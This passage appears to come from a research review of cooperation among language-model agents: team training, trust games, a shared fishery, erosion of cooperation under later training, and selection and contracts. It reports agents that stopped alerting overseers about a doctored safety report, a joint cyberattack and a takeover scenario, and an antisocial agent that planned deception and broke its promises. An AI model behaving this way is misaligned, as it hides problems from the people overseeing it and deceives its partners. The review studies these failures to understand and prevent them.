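| Taking control from humans | All agents | 100% of runs | At most 7% from step 100 |
| Doctored safety report | At least 99% of engineers | 68% of engineers | 36% at the lowest point, 53% at step 200 |
| Joint cyberattack | All agents | 77% of runs | 20% at step 100, 0–3% from step 150 |

Testing only for refusal would have revealed almost no problems at any stage. But one agent's refusal doesn't stop another from going ahead, and if another does, the people in charge may not find out unless somebody tells them.

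The agents mostly still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, they considered alerting the evaluation team in their reasoning in at least 97 per cent of runs up to step 180, long after they had almost stopped sending alerts. This figure then dropped to 70 per cent at step 200.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting fell because training rewarded what happened inside the team but never rewarded telling anyone outside it. This is plausible but incomplete, because training does not consistently encourage or discourage an action that has no effect on the reward. A missing reward alone should therefore not make reporting disappear. Training must also have strengthened something that competes with reporting, such as settling problems among teammates or working only on the task. Nor do the results from the doctored-report scenario fit a steady drift away from outsiders, since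 reporting there had recovered to 68 per cent by step 190 before it declined again.

The decline in reporting may not require a team. Zarov and colleagues cite earlier work in which single agents also reported less when their tasks became more complex or offered other ways to respond. Running one agent on the same tasks with the same deadline would show how much of the decline comes from the shared reward.

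They plan to try rewarding reports directly. A reward for every report would teach a model to raise false alarms, so the designer would have to penalise those. Suppose a correct report earns 1 point and a false alarm loses $c$ points. An agent that thinks a problem is real with probability $p$ then gains by reporting when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 1$, the agent should report a problem only if it thinks the problem is more likely than not to be real. With $c = 0.25$, it should report any problem it considers at least 20 per cent likely. The lower threshold makes sense if a missed problem does much more harm than a wasted check.

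### Teaching a model what its users are like

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed how a model treats people without games or rewards. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B to predict the text of invented news articles, research papers, policy briefs and forum threads about how people use AI assistants. The documents came in matched sets based on 1,625 realistic scenarios, and only the users' main motive differed within each set.

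In one training document, a forum thread, a brand strategist asks an assistant to analyse competitors. The strategist wants to help a struggling cooperative of artisans in the prosocial version, and to manipulate a rival's clients into breaking their contracts in the antisocial version. In a third version the user pursues their own legitimate goals, and in a fourth the user just wants to finish the task. Each version of the training data had about 12,400 documents, and Kumar and colleagues trained three models on each.

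This experiment tests how much a model's beliefs about people affect its behaviour, though it does not use a prosocial reward. The models learned the beliefs easily. When antisocial documents made up only 1 per cent of the training text, the models endorsed the antisocial account of users 64 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after training on ordinary web text.

Kumar and colleagues then had the models play the sender in a trust game with $10. Some prompts included a record of how the receiver had treated earlier senders. In one variation, a random device with the same record decided how much to return. The table shows the average amount sent.

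| Receiver and record | Original model | Prosocial | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, ten fair exchanges | $6.2 | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| User of an AI assistant, ten fair exchanges | $6.0 | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Person, ten exploitative exchanges | $3.9 | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Random device, ten exploitative exchanges | $3.6 | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial models distrusted people, and users of AI assistants most of all, even those who had always been fair. Caution with money alone does not explain this, because the models sent most of it to a device with a terrible record.

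The prosocial models sent $4.3 to people who had cheated others ten times in a row, which makes them look easy to exploit. Prosocial training did little to create this weakness, since the original model sent almost as much. The prosocial models were not consistently forgiving, because they sent nothing after only three exploitative exchanges. They may send more after ten because they read long records badly.

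### Suspicion and harmful requests

Kumar and colleagues gave each model 300 tasks in harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions. The antisocial models attributed negative intent to 78 per cent of the harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for every other model.

The prosocial models took evidence of bad intentions into account. Their estimated probability of negative intent was 29 percentage points higher when an ambiguous request followed five exploitative requests than when it followed five well-meant ones. The difference was only 9 points for the original model and zero for the antisocial models. Kumar and colleagues interpret the latter result as a failure to revise a judgement, but the antisocial models already saw negative intent in 99 per cent of ambiguous requests, so their estimates had almost no room to rise.

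Despite their suspicion, the antisocial models helped more with malicious requests than the original model did, and less with harmless ones. On a scale from 0 for refusal to 1 for full help, they averaged 0.27 on malicious requests and 0.79 on harmless ones, compared with 0.03 and 0.87 for the original model.

Their behaviour also got worse more broadly. On eight open-ended questions that often reveal misaligned models, a judge rated the original model's answers at 84 out of 100 for alignment and the antisocial models' answers at 23. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which training a model on bad advice in one narrow field made it misbehave in general, while training on good advice did not.

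One explanation is that the antisocial documents taught the models how a bad assistant behaves. To test this, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the documents to leave out descriptions of the assistant's character, and the alignment rating stayed low, at 30. They also trained models on text about misaligned AI from the data released with *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), and those models scored 85. Descriptions of people therefore seem to affect the rating even without descriptions of the assistant. The ratings are rough because each model answered only eight questions, once each, but the small sample can't explain a drop of 60 points.

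### One antisocial agent in a shared fishery

Kumar and colleagues also tested groups of five agents that fished from one lake. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, and after the agents fish each month, the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the 50 tons left grow back to 100, so the group can keep fishing indefinitely. The table shows how many groups still had enough fish in the twelfth month, for Qwen and for OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, which Kumar and colleagues used to check their results.

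| Group | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Five original models | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Five prosocial | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

A single antisocial agent ruined every group. Among the Qwen models, it took 23.3 tons on average in the first month while the others took 10 each. That left 36.7 tons, which grew back to 73.4. If the others had kept taking 10 tons each and the antisocial agent had cut its catch to 12, the lake would have run out in the third month. The groups lasted 3.7 months on average.

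The antisocial agent also lied. In every run, its private notes for the first month included a plan to mislead the others, and it later broke its promises about its catch 82 per cent of the time. In one run, it chose a catch just above the agreed limit because the excess could be "easily explained away", then apologised to the others and called it a mistake.

The original Qwen models kept the lake's fish stock from collapsing without any help, so the result for one prosocial agent shows only that the agent did no harm. Groups of only prosocial agents did worse than groups of the original models, with both Qwen and OLMo. The training format may explain some of this, since the models sometimes produced article-like text when they should have named a catch. Kumar and colleagues gave the Qwen models extra training to reduce such failures, but some remained. Another possible explanation is that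 believing in other people's good motives does not make a model restrain itself.

Several other results also replicated on OLMo. Prosocial models sent more than antisocial ones to an unfamiliar person ($3.4 against $1.1), and antisocial training again produced the lowest alignment rating. But the prosocial OLMo models expected slightly less money back than the antisocial ones. They also sent more to the device with the exploitative record, the reverse of the Qwen result.

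### What spread and what did not

Avalon-M1-Mini learned to work in a team but applied little of this in games with strangers, even though it was trained far more extensively than any model in the game experiments. Kumar and colleagues' models learned a claim about people from documents and applied it to decisions about money, requests and fish. One likely reason for the difference is that a document can state a general claim directly, while a reward only marks which behaviour worked in one situation.

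The effects of a reward can also spread, as they did from public goods games to text environments. Unlike Avalon's team tasks, those games made agents choose between their own payoff and someone else's, so agents could practise making that choice well. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differ in almost everything else, but it favours training on real dilemmas over teamwork.

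The antisocial documents made nearly every measure worse, while the prosocial ones left the models close to the original on several, partly because the original already behaved well and had little room to improve. Developers should therefore worry at least as much about keeping hostile accounts of users out of the training data as about adding kind ones.

### Flattery, helpfulness and general ability

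A model that has learned to please its partners might flatter its users, as models trained to be warm tend to do. Kumar and colleagues tested for this with 300 requests for personal advice. A judge scored the replies from 1 to 5 on how much they validated the user, avoided direct advice and accepted the user's framing of the problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes the test as measuring excessive protection of the user's "face", the image they want to have of themselves.

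The antisocial models flattered least, with Qwen scores between 2.5 and 3.6. On OLMo they scored 3.7 for validation and 3.9 for framing, while the other models, including the prosocial ones, scored between 4.2 and 4.5. So the prosocial documents did not make OLMo much more flattering than the other documents did. A low score does not always mean good advice. When one user felt unappreciated and wondered whether to skip helping their husband negotiate a repair, an antisocial model described this as a plan to use the task for "emotional leverage".

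Some evidence suggests that document training makes models less inclined to help their own user. Kumar and colleagues had the models choose between pairs of tasks that benefited different people, and estimated a score for each beneficiary. The difference between two scores gives the log-odds of choosing one beneficiary over the other when the tasks are otherwise equal. The original OLMo scored the user 0.7 higher than a third party, so it would choose the user about 67 per cent of the time. After prosocial training it scored the user 1.2 lower, so it would choose the user about 23 per cent of the time.

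This would be a serious change for an agent that is supposed to represent a customer. But antisocial training moved OLMo in the same direction, to −0.85, so the prosocial message cannot be the whole cause. The pattern also differed between model families.

In the same experiment, training on any of the four sets of documents somewhat lowered Qwen's scores on tests of instruction following, truthfulness and social bias, but left its school mathematics scores about the same. The scores were similar whichever motive the documents described, so the loss seems to come from training on a large volume of documents rather than from their moral content.

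Avalon-M1-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks that were not part of its training rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent, and it beat another model built on the same base on every benchmark when each used its better set-up. A model can therefore learn useful skills while training on a shared reward. It is unclear whether cooperation contributed to the gains, because the training also included a great deal of practice in mathematics, programming and research. Avalon-M1-Mini scored lower on two of the three software tests when working as a team than when working alone.

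*You Only Align Once* provides a more direct check. It trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of cooperative argument. The model's score on 1,319 school mathematics problems changed by one problem. On 164 programming problems the total did not change, but the trained model solved 13 that the original had missed and missed 13 that the original had solved. With that much turnover, chance could hide a real change of about 6 percentage points in either direction, so the result rules out a collapse in programming ability but not a modest loss.

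The training may have made the model less obedient. In the same experiment, the researchers placed 100 copies of the trained model in a simulated world where agents need two resources and must trade to survive, and told them to put their own interests first and exploit others. These agents completed 91.5 per cent of their trades, while copies of the original model with the same instructions completed 21.6 per cent.

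The trained agents died with three times as much wealth and were far less likely to starve, so trading honestly was the better selfish strategy in that world. A user who wanted a ruthless negotiator might still see it as a failure to follow instructions. To find out whether cooperative training makes a model disobey its user, an experimenter would need a task in which cooperating leaves the user worse off.

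## Whether trained cooperation survives later training and longer play

An agent that has learned to cooperate can stop cooperating in two ways. A developer can train it further on another reward, which changes its weights. Or its weights can stay the same while its prompt fills with a growing record of what everyone has done as the agent keeps playing. Affonso warns that a company that upgrades its purchasing agent may find that its cooperative negotiator now nearly always defects. This is a different problem, because the new model never had the old one's training.

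### Why a new reward undoes an old one

If training switches from a prosocial reward to the model's own payoff, each update depends only on the model's current probabilities and the new reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating in the current round, so every update makes defection more likely, however the model came to cooperate.

The time this takes is easy to calculate for a model that chooses between two moves and follows the gradient exactly, in infinitely small steps (known as gradient flow). As before, $p$ is the probability of defecting and $z$ is the logit behind it. With a payoff gap of 1, $z$ rises at the rate $p(1-p)$. The time to go from an initial probability $p_0$ to even odds is

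$$T = \frac{1-p_0}{p_0} - \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

The first term dominates when $p_0$ is small, so reducing the initial chance of defecting to a tenth makes the time nearly ten times as long. One unit of time is ten updates with a step size of 0.1. The last column gives the time for supervised training on written examples of defection, where $z$ rises at the rate $1-p$.

| Initial chance of defecting | Time to reach 50% with a selfish reward | Time to reach 50% with examples of defection |
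|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 7.9 |

A model that almost always cooperates takes longer to shift to defection, but it still shifts. The delay can also mislead a tester. A model that starts out defecting 0.1 per cent of the time still defects only about 0.2 per cent of the time halfway through the 1,013 units. It takes nine tenths of those units to reach 1 per cent, and then only 27 units to go from 10 to 90 per cent.

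The delay occurs because a model that almost never defects rarely receives the higher reward for defecting. Training on examples of defection doesn't require the model to try defecting on its own, so cooperating almost every time gives it little protection against such training.

The delay is probably shorter in real training than in this calculation, for two reasons. First, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a single defection among eight answers gets an advantage of about 2.6 when it earns only 1 point more than the others, which makes the early stage about 2.6 times as fast. Second, a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. If it already defects fairly often in some situations, such as after a partner's defection, training there may make it defect more in situations where it almost never did.

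### What could slow the change

A partner that retaliates against defection is the best protection for trained cooperation, because selfish training that counts rewards from later rounds then favors cooperating. But two reciprocal agents that train together and never defect get no practice in retaliating, so updates could gradually weaken that response until defecting brought a higher reward again.

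A KL penalty can stop the change for good, if it is strong enough. The frozen reference copy is normally the model as it was when the new training began, which here is the cooperative one. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$ and unscaled payoffs, training settles at

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{1/\beta}.$$

For a model that initially defects 0.1 per cent of the time, $\beta$ must exceed 0.145 to keep defection below half. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the model ends up defecting 13 per cent of the time, and at 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, it defects almost always. Tennant and colleagues left their library's self-adjusting KL penalty switched on, and their selfish agents still learned to defect nearly always. A stronger penalty would also limit the learning the developer wanted from the new training. The penalty applies only to the prompts used in that training, so it may not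 protect cooperation on other prompts.

The developer could instead keep part of the old reward, such as a penalty for defecting against a cooperator, as Tennant and colleagues did in their mixed reward. Any penalty of more than 1 point outweighs the immediate gain from defecting.

Continued practice works in a similar way. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the games are practice games, which still use the sum of both players' payoffs as the reward and favour cooperation by 2 points. The rest use the model's own payoff and favour defection by 1 point. Cooperation is favoured on average if $2f > 1-f$, so more than a third of the games must be practice games. With GRPO, this threshold rises to a half, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the 2-point and 1-point gaps equal. The calculation assumes that the model cannot tell the two kinds of game apart. If their wording differs, the model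 can learn to cooperate in practice games and defect everywhere else.

### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a language model on a moral or cooperative reward and then on a selfish or competitive one. Tennant and colleagues tested only the opposite order and found that the moral reward partly undid selfish play.

The nearest substitute starts from instruction-tuned models, which their developers have already trained to behave well. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained three of these models to play the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat for at most 200 episodes, using each model's own payoff as the reward. The models then chose between four actions in each of 30 stories about matters such as corruption and whistleblowing. The score averages ratings for harm, deception and similar faults, so lower is better.

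| Model | Before selfish training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.050 | 0.083 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.086 | 0.069 |

Only one of the three models got worse, and with 30 stories that could be chance. On yes-or-no questions about right and wrong, no model's accuracy changed by more than 1 percentage point. A short period of selfish training in one game therefore doesn't seem to ruin a model's moral choices in general. But the stories do not measure whether the model still cooperates in games, and 200 episodes may not extend past the long early stage in which little appears to happen.

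Research on safety training gives more reason for concern. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more good examples started out better, but they deteriorated faster before levelling off, and they ended up worse. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones deteriorated faster at first.

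Ji and colleagues explain this by comparing training to data compression. A model of limited size has to fit all its training text, and new data disturbs its fit to a small dataset far more than its fit to a large one. Safety examples are few compared with pretraining text, so further training mostly disturbs what the model learned from them, and its behaviour moves back towards what pretraining produced.

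They also found that training a model back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning was easier than training it forward to a later one. They measured this by the training loss, which was lower for going back in all 27 comparisons. This is weaker evidence, because the loss also depends on how predictable the text is, and the earlier versions may have written more predictable answers.

A later paper, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), links the reversion to training examples with large gradients, where the target answer is far from what the aligned model would say. For a cooperative model, written examples of defection fall into this group.

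These results probably overstate how quickly a selfish reward would undo cooperation, because they come from supervised examples, which change a model much faster than reward does in the calculation above. Ji and colleagues' experiments also found that more training in the good behaviour did not make a model slower to change, contrary to the calculation's prediction that a model more certain to cooperate always takes longer.

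### Undoing selfishness and undoing cooperation

The success of moral training on selfish agents doesn't reliably predict how selfish training would affect cooperative ones. The utilitarian reward favours cooperation twice as strongly as the selfish reward favours defection. A learner that follows the exact gradient would therefore unlearn defection under the utilitarian reward twice as fast as it would unlearn cooperation under the selfish one, if it started out equally certain to defect or to cooperate.

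The model's original behaviour matters too. If further training tends to pull a model back to that behaviour, a model that cooperated before any training on games might return to cooperation readily and give it up slowly, while the reverse would hold for a model that started out selfish. Tennant and colleagues cannot settle this for their model because it could not give legal answers to the game prompt before training.

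Selfish training probably erodes cooperation when partners do not retaliate. The models that Piche and colleagues trained on their own payoffs became greedy even in the prisoner's dilemma, where they had started out more cooperative. Later training may also reduce cooperation when the reward is not selfish, since public-goods contributions fell sharply during the team training of *Avalon-M1*.

An experimenter could train one copy of a model on a prosocial reward, then train that copy and one without prosocial training each on its own payoff, counting the updates until each defects half the time. This experiment is missing, though it would take little compute at this scale. Repeating it with a reciprocal agent would show whether retaliation protects cooperation in practice.

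### Longer records in unchanged models

Cooperation can also decline without further training. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other in four games for up to 500 rounds. They told the models that the chance of another round was 99 per cent and that they should aim for the highest long-run total. They varied how many past rounds the prompt showed, from none to 80. They therefore tested the effect of a longer record, which normally comes with longer play, rather than the effect of playing more rounds.

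In 10 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four games, the model cooperated at least 95 per cent of the time, however long the record was. In the other 18, cooperation declined as the record grew. The table shows some of the cooperation rates.

| Model and game | 2 rounds shown | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 75% | 23% | 4% |
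| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing the record of past moves altogether does not sustain cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B contributed in only 3 per cent of public-goods rounds when it saw no history, because an agent cannot reciprocate moves it cannot see.

An agent that sees only the last two rounds is forgiving by default, because a defection soon drops out of its prompt. If the prompt covers 80 rounds, the agent continues to see the defection and the retaliation that followed, and each new defection gives it more reason to defect again. When Liu and colleagues paired a copy of Llama 4 Scout that saw 80 rounds with one that saw two, the copy with the longer record cooperated 28 percentage points less.

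To test whether the prompt's length or its content had reduced cooperation, researchers replaced 78 of the 80 rounds in the prompt with invented records of mutual cooperation. This restored much of the lost cooperation in all five models tested, even though the prompt still showed 80 rounds, so content matters more than length.

The proposed explanation is that bad records make models think less about the future. At 80 rounds, the models used words about betrayal and risk in their reasoning about as often as they did with short records, but used words about trust and sustained cooperation less often. Models that kept cooperating also wrote more about the long term. Word counts alone are weak support for this explanation, because a model that has decided to defect will naturally write less about cooperating.

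### Remedies for the memory curse

Liu and colleagues therefore tested the explanation by training. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on reasoning from public goods games, chosen because it looked ahead to later rounds. With 80 rounds shown, cooperation rose in all four games:

| Game | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods (used in training) | 50% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Trust game | 35% | 100% |
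| Traveler's dilemma | 17% | 96% |

In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim a sum, and the lower claimant earns a bonus at the other's expense. Cooperating means making the highest claim, which had a different label from contributing in the training game, so the model had learned more than a label. But 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so they may have taught the model to cooperate rather than to look ahead. The players also faced only copies of themselves. Testing the fine-tuned model against a defector would show whether it had become an unconditional cooperator.

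Letting models answer without written reasoning often increased cooperation too. In the game where reasoning reduced Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation most, the model cooperated 7 per cent of the time with reasoning and 100 per cent without it. But a model that answers at once may be cooperating out of habit, which would make it easy to exploit. The invented records would also make an agent easy to exploit, because they would hide a real defector's history. It would be fairer to keep the true record and train the agent to forgive isolated defections, as generous tit-for-tat does.

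### What ordinary post-training does to long games

In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), much the same team, then tested whether training makes models more sensitive to long records. They compared three released versions of models from seven families, ranging from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: the base model after pretraining, the version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds and saw either the last two rounds or the last forty. The table shows averages across six games.

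| Version | Change in cooperation when forty rounds replace two | Families in which cooperation fell |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1 point | 2 of 7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −8 points | 7 of 7 |
| After preference or reward training | −11 points | 7 of 7 |

This was ordinary post-training meant to make models more useful, not training to play games selfishly. Most of the extra decline appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which contained no game payoffs to maximise. In six of the seven families, both later versions lost more cooperation than the base model did. The exception was InternLM2, where the base model lost 7.6 points and the later versions lost less than 3.

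The base models also cooperated more overall, but that may not mean much. With forty rounds shown, the base version of SmolLM2 cooperated about 99 per cent of the time or more in five games, whatever the payoffs. In the traveler's dilemma, it made nearly the lowest claims possible, the uncooperative choice. A habit of picking the first option would explain both results if the prompts listed cooperation first in those five games and the lowest claim first in the traveler's dilemma. The choices of a model with that habit wouldn't depend on the record either. The base versions of OLMo and Nemotron responded to payoffs in several games, and their later versions still lost more cooperation than the base versions when shown the longer record. Post-training therefore seems to have a real effect, though the average may exaggerate it.

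In the same experiments, DeepSeekMath's public-goods cooperation fell from about 36 to 4 per cent after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Nemotron's average cooperation across five games rose from 39 to 53 per cent after training in following instructions, then stayed between 52 and 54 per cent through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and software repair. Although none of these models had been trained to cooperate, the contrast means a developer cannot assume that later training is harmless just because it is unrelated to games.

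## Cooperative agents among selfish ones, and rules that protect them

Selection can make a population of agents more selfish without changing any model's weights. If companies drop the agents that earn little and copy those that earn a lot, selfish agents will spread wherever they earn more, which depends on the other agents they meet.

### Ten-round matches in a mixed population

Suppose a large population contains unconditional cooperators, tit-for-tat players and agents that always defect. They meet at random for ten-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. The table shows what the row player earns in a match.

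| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against tit-for-tat | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Defector** | 40 | 13 | 10 |

In a population of only unconditional cooperators and defectors, a defector earns 10 points more per match than a cooperator, whatever the mix. When agents copy the higher earners, the cooperators therefore disappear and the average score falls towards 10.

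If a share $t$ of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest defect, a tit-for-tat player averages $30t + 9(1-t) = 9 + 21t$ points and a defector averages $13t + 10(1-t) = 10 + 3t$. Tit-for-tat earns more once $t$ exceeds 1/18, or about 6 per cent. It can spread from such a small share because it earns 17 points more than a defector when playing against tit-for-tat players, and only 1 point less when playing against defectors.

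A single tit-for-tat player among 99 defectors is unlikely to take over the population. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* calculates the probability that it eventually does as 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage.

### How defectors return

Once the defectors are gone, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators both earn 30 points in every match. Selection no longer favours either, so the share of unconditional cooperators can drift upwards by chance. Someone who monitored only scores or cooperation rates would not notice this drift.

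Let $c$ be that share when a defector arrives. The defector averages $40c + 13(1-c) = 13 + 27c$ points, which is more than 30 once $c$ exceeds 17/27, or about 63 per cent. When $c$ is 80 per cent, the defector averages 34.6 points and others start to copy it. The unconditional cooperators then decline fastest, because they earn nothing from defectors. Cooperation recovers if more than one agent in 18 still plays tit-for-tat when the unconditional cooperators are gone, and otherwise the defectors take over.

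Mistakes make this more likely, because unconditional cooperators avoid tit-for-tat's cycles of retaliation, so selection favours them while defectors are absent. This is an indirect invasion, in which a harmless strategy makes it possible for a harmful one to invade. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports simulations by García and van Veelen in which such invasions caused most changes of regime, and more than 80 per cent of them in populations above 500.

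A developer that releases unconditional cooperators therefore affects other people's agents too. A defector earns 40 points a match against each of them instead of 13, so every agent can score more by defecting.

### Selection among prompted language models

Experiments on selection among language models have used prompted agents, not agents trained to cooperate. Willis, Du and colleagues (*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, 2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write prisoner's dilemma strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes. GPT-4o turned these strategies into programs. Populations of 12 players then played 1,000-round matches. After each set of matches, a copy of one player replaced another player chosen at random, and high earners were more likely to be copied. This continued until all 12 players had the same attitude.

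The three attitudes started in equal numbers, so each would take over in a third of runs by chance. Under the basic prompt, aggressive players took over in 14 per cent of runs with GPT-4o and 4 per cent with Claude. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, those figures rose to 66 and 36 per cent. Against aggressive opponents, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 points a round and its cooperative ones 1.55, which gave aggression an advantage where it was already common.

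Random errors usually helped the aggressive players. For example, after Claude had criticised and rewritten its strategies, reversing a tenth of all moves raised the share of runs in which aggressive players succeeded from 16 to 37 per cent. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors hide aggression because a victim cannot tell a deliberate defection from an accident.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues used much larger populations in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, first posted in February 2026. They prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write "selfish" or "collective" strategies as programs. Each of 512 simulated users chose a model and an attitude, and their agents played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. Agents saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round.

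After each set of games, every user looked at one other user's payoff and sometimes copied that user's choice. The chance of copying was 50 per cent if the other user had earned the same and at most 73 per cent if the other user had earned more, so selection was mild. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 for the lowest possible total payoff and 100 for the highest.

| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Welfare |
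|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |
| Shared danger, avoided if half contribute | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |

In small groups, collective agents sometimes meet only each other and do very well. If half the users choose collective agents, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of them, but a group of 64 almost never does. The payoffs also changed with group size, because the public goods game always doubled the pot. A player who contributed 1 point got back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Some of the collapse therefore comes from a stronger temptation to free-ride in large groups, and a multiplier that grew with group size might have prevented part of it.

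Selection can also increase cooperation. In Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), agents decided how much to give each other, and the higher-earning half of each generation passed its strategies to new agents through the prompt. Cooperation rose reliably with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not with GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash. But Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues point out in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) that the way a model rewrites strategies could cause such a change without selection.

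Their own experiment, which was not a mixed-motive game, shows that selection can also remove a trait nobody meant to remove. Prompted copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions in a market that charged them for every token they wrote. New agents with altered versions of successful agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. Accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent, although the market did not penalise correct answers. Cooperation could disappear in the same way if it took more computation than defection.

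### Rules that change the best reply

Rules can make cooperation the more profitable choice, and selection then works in its favour. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compared four kinds of rule in four social dilemmas. The models had selfish instructions and no extra training. Under the standard payoffs, the rules work as follows:

- Repetition makes cooperating the better reply to a partner who retaliates.
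- With reputation, players change partners every round but see each new partner's record, so later partners can retaliate on behalf of earlier ones. A player who punishes a cheat also acquires a record of defecting, so one version showed whom past partners had faced and how those players had behaved.
- In mediation, players can hand their move to a mediator with a published plan, such as cooperating if both players delegate and defecting if only one does. Against a player who delegates, delegating earns 3 points and defecting earns 1. Delegating never earns less than defecting, whatever the other player does.
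- A contract makes payments depend on the players' moves. Suppose that anyone who defects owes the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 points for cooperating. Against a defector, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1.

The models themselves proposed the mediators' plans and the contracts, then voted on them. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defected and 100 is the payoff if everyone cooperated. Gemini had its reasoning switched on.

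| Rule | All models | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 9 | −13 |
| Repetition | 59 | 63 | 62 | 59 | 54 | 50 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32 | 28 | 38 | 33 | 40 | 34 |
| Reputation, longer record | 23 | 15 | 27 | 28 | 32 | 26 |
| Mediation | 70 | 87 | 86 | 76 | 58 | 24 |
| Contract | 80 | 106 | 56 | 83 | 78 | 45 |

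Gemini could exceed 100 because contracts let it collect payments from other players. Claude did worse with contracts than with mediation, partly because it was sometimes too generous. GPT-4o often failed to delegate even when delegating was clearly better. Reputation worked less well than hoped because the models did not reward good records. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record.

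Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which the higher-earning models became more common. Without a rule, the gain from cooperation fell from 7 to 2 per cent. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 99 per cent.

This simulation only changed the proportions of six existing models, so no new strategy could appear. It could not test whether unconditional cooperators would spread and let defectors back in, which is a danger in repeated games. A signed contract reduces that danger because it penalizes defectors even when their victims would never retaliate. But agents have to sign it first, and everyone rejecting every contract and defecting is still an equilibrium.

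### Contracts that agents write themselves

Wording and enforcement affect how well a contract works. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of prompted models crossed a board of coloured squares. Each player lacked chips for some of the squares and could promise to use its own chips for the other's moves in return for the same help. Without contracts, the models broke 32 per cent of these promises on average, ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B. Some did so only because they had run out of chips.

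On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract. A contract in code, which made the payments automatically, raised this to 79 per cent. A contract in ordinary language, which another model interpreted at every turn, lowered it to 46 per cent. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to reach the goal, but agents with the ordinary-language contract more often treated it as a reason to refuse further trades.

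When only one player needed help, the code contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. The stronger player therefore had little selfish reason to sign it.

### Who does the punishing

Punishment creates a second dilemma. Everyone benefits when someone fines a free rider, but only the punisher gives up some payoff to do it, so each player would rather leave it to others.

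In a public goods experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B chose the group that allowed fines and rewards at least 97 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o1-mini chose it 28 per cent of the time. The three conventional models almost never used the fines, whereas people in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded. None of the three free-rode, so their willingness to contribute may have sustained cooperation more than the threat of a fine did.

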